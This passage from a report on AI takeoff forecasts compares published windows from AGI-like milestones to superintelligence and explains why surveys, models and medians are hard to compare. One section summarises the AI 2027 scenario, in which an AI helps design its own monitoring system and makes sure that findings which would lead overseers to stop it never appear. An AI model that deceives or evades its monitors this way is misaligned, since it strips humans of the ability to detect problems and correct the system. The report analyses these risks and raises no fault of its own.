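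They describe a "state of vulnerability" that is closer to a usable milestone. Society reaches it when AI systems have, or could get, enough abilities, resources and permissions to cause loss of control if something went wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger. Governments could partly check for this state by recording which AI systems run power grids or military equipment and what those systems have permission to do.

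However, the state of vulnerability doesn't close the window. Stix and colleagues think people could stay in that state indefinitely without disaster if they monitored AI closely, restricted what it can do and prepared for emergencies. The state would work better as a milestone for the start of that work, or as an early limit on when the window might close.

### Recognising the close

The point of no return is the closing date that matters most, because it marks when action can no longer work. But people may recognise it only afterwards, if at all. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a creeping problem because the moment it happens may be hard to pinpoint, especially in advance. Damage might appear only long after control is lost.

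In AI 2027, humans lose the evidence that they are losing control as they lose it. Agent-5 helped design the system that monitors it, knows which findings would make the committee stop, and makes sure those findings never appear. The economy booms, new medicines arrive every week, and people trust AI more the longer it goes without a disaster. After many of their predicted disasters fail to happen, some AI safety researchers admit they were wrong.

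According to Lifland, the scenario's slowdown ending also has a deal between the United States and China, but the American AI is aligned. An ordinary citizen in 2029 would have trouble telling which ending was under way, and so whether people could still change the future or had lost the chance two years earlier.

A shutdown drill wouldn't settle whether humans had lost control. In the story, officials agree in August 2027 to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres. A drill would show whether the switches work, but a system that was trying to win trust would cooperate with it. The drill also couldn't show whether officials would use the switches against the advice of an AI they relied on every day. In mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but almost always gets it.

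Some earlier signs are easier to observe. Officials could record whether at least one of the systems monitoring the most capable AI was built without that AI's help, how often they reject its recommendations, and whether essential services could still run for a month without it. None of these signs marks the point of no return. Officials might rarely reject the AI's recommendations simply because the recommendations are good, and in AI 2027 the first condition would stop being met in November 2027, only a month before the last chance to intervene.

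Because the date is so uncertain, it makes sense to plan for an early close but be cautious about concluding that the window has already closed. Someone who assumes too early a date will finish safety work sooner than necessary, which may make it more expensive or lower in quality, while someone who assumes too late a date may finish after the work has stopped mattering. But people who wrongly conclude that the window has closed will abandon work that could still have helped.

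## Why published window figures are hard to compare

Published windows differ in more than their milestones. Forecasters also make different assumptions and arrive at their numbers in different ways.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Most of the forecasts so far come from people with a model or a detailed view of AI research. Surveys and forecasting platforms also give figures, but for different milestones.

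*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the best-known early survey, asked experts when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median answer gave HLMI an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050, and the experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years later.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its newest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2042. In 2016, their estimate was 2061. Each figure dates only one event, but a window needs a start and an end. Earlier rounds came closer to measuring a window by asking researchers what they expected 2 years and 30 years after human-level AI. Fixing the length and asking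 for a probability is sensible because it works even for people who think the closing event may never happen.

The Metaculus forecasting question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) covers the window from weak artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the first superintelligent AI. On 26 October 2026, the median of 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, with quartiles at 8.45 and 117 months.

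The table puts these figures beside the main ones from earlier sections.

| Source | Date | Opening | Closing | Length | Conditions | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2016 | HLMI | Superintelligence | Under 30 years | HLMI arrives | Survey |
| Davidson | 2023 | 20%-AI | 100%-AI | 3 years | AGI before 2100 | Model, adjusted by judgement |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI does 20% of economic tasks | AI does more than 95% | About 10 years | AI stays aligned | Judgement |
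| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | SC | ASI | 13 months | SC in March 2027, no growth in training compute | Model |
| FutureSearch | April 2025 | SAR | SIAR | 1 year | SAR in 2027 | Judgement |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings | December 2025 | AC | ASI | About 5 years | Computing power grows | Model |
| Lifland on AXRP | Before April 2026 | AC | ASI | 2 years | Computing power grows | Model, adjusted by judgement |
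| Greenblatt | 2026 | Parity in AI research | Top-expert-dominating AI | 1.75 years | Parity before 2035 | Judgement |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI research fully automated | Progress ten times faster | 17 months | No limits from computing power or data | Model |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent AI | 28.1 months | Weak AGI arrives | Pooled predictions |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | The day of the forecast | SAR | 2 to 14 months | No deliberate slowdown | Model and judgement |

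Only two of the eleven rows share both an opening and a closing milestone, and both of them come from Lifland.

### One word for different thresholds

Two sources can use the same term for different things. AI Impacts' survey defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues quote a much weaker definition of HLMI, as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. An AI system could meet the second definition years before the first.

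The meaning of AGI varies even more. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post, lists the tests that Metaculus uses. A weakly general AI has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reasoning, beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The tests for a general AI include a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assembling a model Ferrari. In its charts, the AI Futures Project uses AGI to mean TED-AI, which matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks but doesn't have to do physical ones.

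Small changes in the wording of the closing milestone can also change the length of the window. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 32.6 months from weak AGI to superintelligent AI, but 22.4 months, about 10 months shorter, from weak AGI to a "superintelligent oracle".

Mixing definitions can create a window where there isn't one. In AI Impacts' newest survey, researchers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2042 and an even chance that all occupations could be automated by 2098. The definitions leave almost no room for a gap, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation too. The 56 years between the dates are therefore not a window between very capable AI and AI that can replace everyone. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, and that the wording of the questions may explain part of it.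 In the previous survey, as Sarma and colleagues note, the two wordings gave medians more than 69 years apart. Anyone who takes an opening date from one question and a closing date from another could make an error of the same size.

### Conditions that change the answer

The 13-month window from SC to ASI is conditional on SC arriving in March 2027. In the AI Futures Model, early arrivals tend to go with fast takeoffs, so the same forecasters might expect a longer window if SC came in 2032. The 13-month figure is therefore shorter than the average across possible arrival dates would be.

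Kokotajlo and Lifland also assumed no growth in the company's computing power for training, which raises the upper end of their range. Their 13-month estimate and Lifland's later 2-year estimate use different assumptions about this growth as well as different start milestones.

A third condition is that nobody slows AI down on purpose. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it hadn't been clear about this. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and similar delays, but the group hadn't thought much about it, and some members had assumed there would be no such delays. Since August all of its forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A change between an early 2026 forecast and a late 2026 one could therefore come partly from this clarification.

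Some figures apply only if AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on its panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival date of 2050. Someone who held both views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), so their overall median date would be later than 2050. Davidson's figure of 3 years from 20%-AI to 100%-AI has a similar condition.

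The choice of respondents is an unstated condition on survey-based window figures. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers went into the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less than they used to. This could greatly affect window estimates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. Both groups accepted that AI might come to improve itself, so asking only whether this is possible would not reveal the difference.

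Figures also go out of date quickly. AI Impacts' respondents answered in December 2024, more than 18 months before their views were published. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Davidson's model, with the settings he chose, predicted AGI in 2040, but AI Futures say that newer data on computing power and algorithms bring its medians forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

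### Model output and the forecaster's own view

With Lifland's settings, the median time from AC to ASI in the AI Futures Model is about 5 years, but his own median was 2 years. Both medians fit his December 2025 estimates that the chance of ASI within three years was below half in the model and above half in his own view. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment and arrived at about a year and a half.

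A quotation of "the AI Futures forecast" could mean either the model's 5-year window or Lifland's own 2-year one. Lifland's window is shorter but opens later. He put the median date for AC at mid-2032, compared with late 2030 in the model, mostly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. Combining his date with the model's window would give people more total time than either forecast does.

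Adjusted views deserve more weight when a forecaster can name what the model omits and say which way that would shift the forecast, as Lifland did with AI's effects on chip production. But they are harder to check because they rely on the forecaster's judgement, whereas others can reproduce a model's result by running it with the same settings.

### Runs that never reach the end

Some simulations have no closing date. AI Futures describes runs in which the intelligence explosion fizzles and ASI has to wait for more computing power.

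Human forecasters also allow for very long takeoffs. In a July 2025 copy of the Metaculus question, the median was 29.9 months, but forecasters put 12.1% of the probability on more than 600 months, or 50 years. If someone excluded those cases because they "aren't really takeoffs", the new median would be the old 44th percentile, since half of the remaining 87.9% is about 44%. Interpolating between the published quartiles on a logarithmic scale puts that at roughly 22 months. The median window would be about eight months shorter, even though no forecaster had changed their prediction.

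### Why medians can't be subtracted

Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median date for SIAR in November 2027 and the median date for ASI in April 2028, five months later. In between, AI has to make progress that would take people 95 years on their own. Doing that in five months requires

average multiplier = 95 × 12 ÷ 5 = 228

But the multiplier starts this stage at 250 and rises to 2,000, so it cannot average 228. Even if it stayed at 250, 95 years of progress would take about four and a half months. With the rising multiplier, it takes about two months, which is also the median in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulations.

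The extra three months come from subtracting one median from another. If a takeoff had two independent steps, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 30 months, the median for each step would be 2 months. The nine equally likely totals would be 2, 3, 3, 4, 31, 31, 32, 32 and 60 months, with a median of 31. Someone who knew only the median total and the median first step would subtract 2 from 31 and conclude that the second step takes 29 months, when it usually takes 1 or 2.

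As with Greenblatt's milestones, there are several chances for a long delay, so the median total includes a long delay even though the median step doesn't. If the two steps were always fast together or slow together, the possible totals would be 2, 4 and 60 months, the median would be 4, and the subtraction would work. Real forecasts fall between these cases.

Kokotajlo and Lifland fix the date of the superhuman coder (SC) in their simulations, so their 13 months from SC to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a median duration. The date of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) varies between simulations, so the 9 months between the median dates for SAR and ASI is not necessarily the median time between them.

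On Metaculus, too, it is easy to mistake the gap between two median dates for the median window. On 26 October 2026 the median date was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, a gap of 38 months. But the median answer to the direct question about the window to superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* found the same mismatch in older numbers, with about 57 months from subtraction and 25.82 from the direct question. Its author had checked that the direct question ended at the same kind of strong AI, but wasn't sure how that question defined weak AGI.

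Readers of that post suggested that the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, that different people answer the different questions, and that forecasters forget to update. All three probably contribute. About 1,800 people had answered the question on weakly general AI by October 2026, five times as many as had answered the one on the window. The lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, a month in the past. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system already met the criteria and that Metaculus had yet to confirm it, but others had probably just left old predictions in place.

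### Three figures with the same closing milestone

Some published windows can be extended or cut so that they all end at superintelligence, but each conversion needs an assumption that the original forecaster may not share.

Davidson's window is the simplest to convert to one that ends at superintelligence. His median time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI is 3 years, and he guessed that superintelligence would follow within a year unless people chose to go slower. If that always held, each possible window would lengthen by at most a year, so the median would be between 3 and 4 years. Converting it this way avoids adding medians, but it means treating his guess as a firm limit and assuming that he means roughly the same by superintelligence as other forecasters do.

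Greenblatt's 1.75-year window ends at top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Extending it to superintelligence (ASI) requires a second forecast, and Lifland's medians are the obvious choice. They put TED-AI 1.25 years after AC and ASI 2 years after AC, a difference of 0.75 years.

 

Subtracting these two medians introduces less error than subtracting dates, because both windows open at the same moment in the same simulations, and a run that is slow to reach TED-AI is usually slow to reach ASI too. Adding Lifland's difference of 0.75 years gives 2.5 years. Multiplying the whole window by his ratio of 1.6 instead gives 2.8 years. Either way, Greenblatt might not agree with Lifland about the last step.

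Chan and colleagues' calculation closes when progress is ten times faster than at the start, which isn't a level of ability at all. But their formula still limits how long superintelligence could take. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so n doublings take

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.76ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.76)

Five doublings take 14 months and ten take 17.5. The total never exceeds 19 months, however many doublings superintelligence needs. This assumes that returns to research stay constant and that software alone can reach superintelligence before it hits a ceiling. If returns are low enough that each doubling takes longer than the last, which Chan and colleagues' estimates allow, the limit disappears and the window could last many years.

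| Opening | Published window | Window to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 20%-AI (Davidson) | 3 years to 100%-AI | 3 to 4 years |
| Parity in AI research (Greenblatt) | 1.75 years to top-expert-dominating AI | 2.5 to 3 years |
| AI research fully automated (Chan and colleagues) | 17 months to tenfold speed | Up to 19 months |

When windows close at the same milestone, those that open at a more demanding milestone are shorter. The three forecasts would show this pattern even if they assumed the same pace of progress, so they may disagree less than the published numbers suggest. (The order of the first two openings isn't certain, since AI research could reach parity before AI can do 20% of the world's cognitive work.) Lifland's 2 years from AC to ASI doesn't fit the pattern. Greenblatt expects AC to come before parity, so a window from AC should be longer than 2.5 years. Lifland therefore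 seems to expect faster progress than Greenblatt, though the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

Several other figures can't be converted:

- Davidson's 10 years for the spread of AI through the economy ends when employers have adopted it, and superintelligence could arrive long before that.
- His estimate of how much normal progress AI could squeeze into a year has no closing milestone.
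- AI Impacts' newest dates give no time after HLMI.
- The November 2026 forecast for SAR could be extended to superintelligence, but it opens on a calendar date, so the window shrinks every day without any change in the forecast.
- Metaculus's 28.1 months already ends at something called superintelligent AI, but if the forum post is right about the definition, that is closer to general AI than to ASI.

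Windows that close at a decisive strategic advantage or at loss of control can't be converted either, because those events depend on what rivals and governments do.

### Agreement about AGI can hide disagreement about the window

A decade ago, people who argued about AI risk often disagreed about whether AGI was 20 years away or more than 100. Now even many sceptics expect it within ten years. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra suspects that the disagreement has moved from when AGI will arrive to what will happen afterward.

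In one author's scenario, AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics by mid-2028. People who accept that date can still disagree widely about what happens next.

| View | What happens after mid-2028 | Window to radical superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | AI improves itself far beyond human ability, then develops centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days | Months |
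| Slow takeoff | The feedback loop has to wait for AI to automate chip-making and the rest of its physical supply chain | Years |
| Sceptical | Research goes modestly faster, or just keeps up its old pace | None, because there is no takeoff |

All three groups would give the same answer if asked when AGI will arrive, but very different advice about whether to slow AI down.

Cotra proposes measuring how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these physical fields make in each calendar year. This measure doesn't require a definition of superintelligence, and outsiders could observe it. But she describes a weakness in using it as a warning. On the fast view, physical technology hardly improves while AI is improving itself, so the measure would stay flat through most of the window.

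She also points out that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version of it in mind. This makes their windows look longer, because lowering the bar for AGI so that it arrives a year earlier, with nothing else changed, adds a year to the window from AGI to superintelligence.

Two people can also seem to agree on both dates and still have different windows. A forecaster who commented on the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking his numbers, he decided that he was close to Lifland on both milestones, but a little earlier on AC and a little later on TED-AI. Both differences lengthen the window. If AC came six months earlier and TED-AI six months later, a 1.25-year window would become 2.25 years.

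### What a comparable figure should state

Most of these problems would go away if forecasters published a few more details with each number:

- the opening and closing events, each with a test that someone could apply
- the date of the forecast or, for a survey, the date of the answers
- any assumed arrival date, the growth in computing power, and whether anyone slows AI down
- whether the number is a model's output or a person's view, and both numbers if they differ
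- the chance that the window closes within one, three and ten years, and the chance that it never closes
- whether the length comes from timing each simulation, from a direct question or from subtracting dates
- whose window it is, and when that group would learn that it had opened

Lifland's December 2025 odds for the time from AC to ASI are easier to compare than most published figures. He defined both milestones, gave the model's odds beside his own and didn't rely on a single median. But until August 2026 readers couldn't be sure whether he was allowing for a deliberate slowdown, and the odds count from the day a company reaches AC, which outsiders may learn about much later.

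A complete figure is still of little use if it starts and stops at the wrong events for the decision at hand.

| Decision | Opening milestone | Closing milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train for six years before working on AI safety | Today | Point of no return |
| How long a company's safety team can spend studying a new system | AC | SAR |
| Whether a law can take effect in time | The day legislators learn of AC | TED-AI, or earlier if people might lose control first |
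| How soon officials need a way to switch off data centres | SAR | Loss of control |
| How to respond to a rival country's lead | The rival's AI starts doing much of its AI research | Decisive strategic advantage |
| How fast to retrain workers | AI actually does 20% of economic tasks | AI does more than 95% |

The events that matter most for a decision are often the hardest to verify. In *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, one member of the forecasting group discusses this trade-off. The forecaster cared most about existential risk and noted that a catastrophe could happen before any system met a given definition of AGI, which was a reason to forecast human disempowerment directly, or the point of no return before it. Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question about the first year in which world energy use exceeds 130% of every earlier year's was a much easier alternative to verify, because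 anyone could check the answer in published statistics. That question would suit an energy ministry, but the forecaster expected economic effects to lag behind the most dangerous capabilities, so a safety team that waited for the energy figures would probably start too late.
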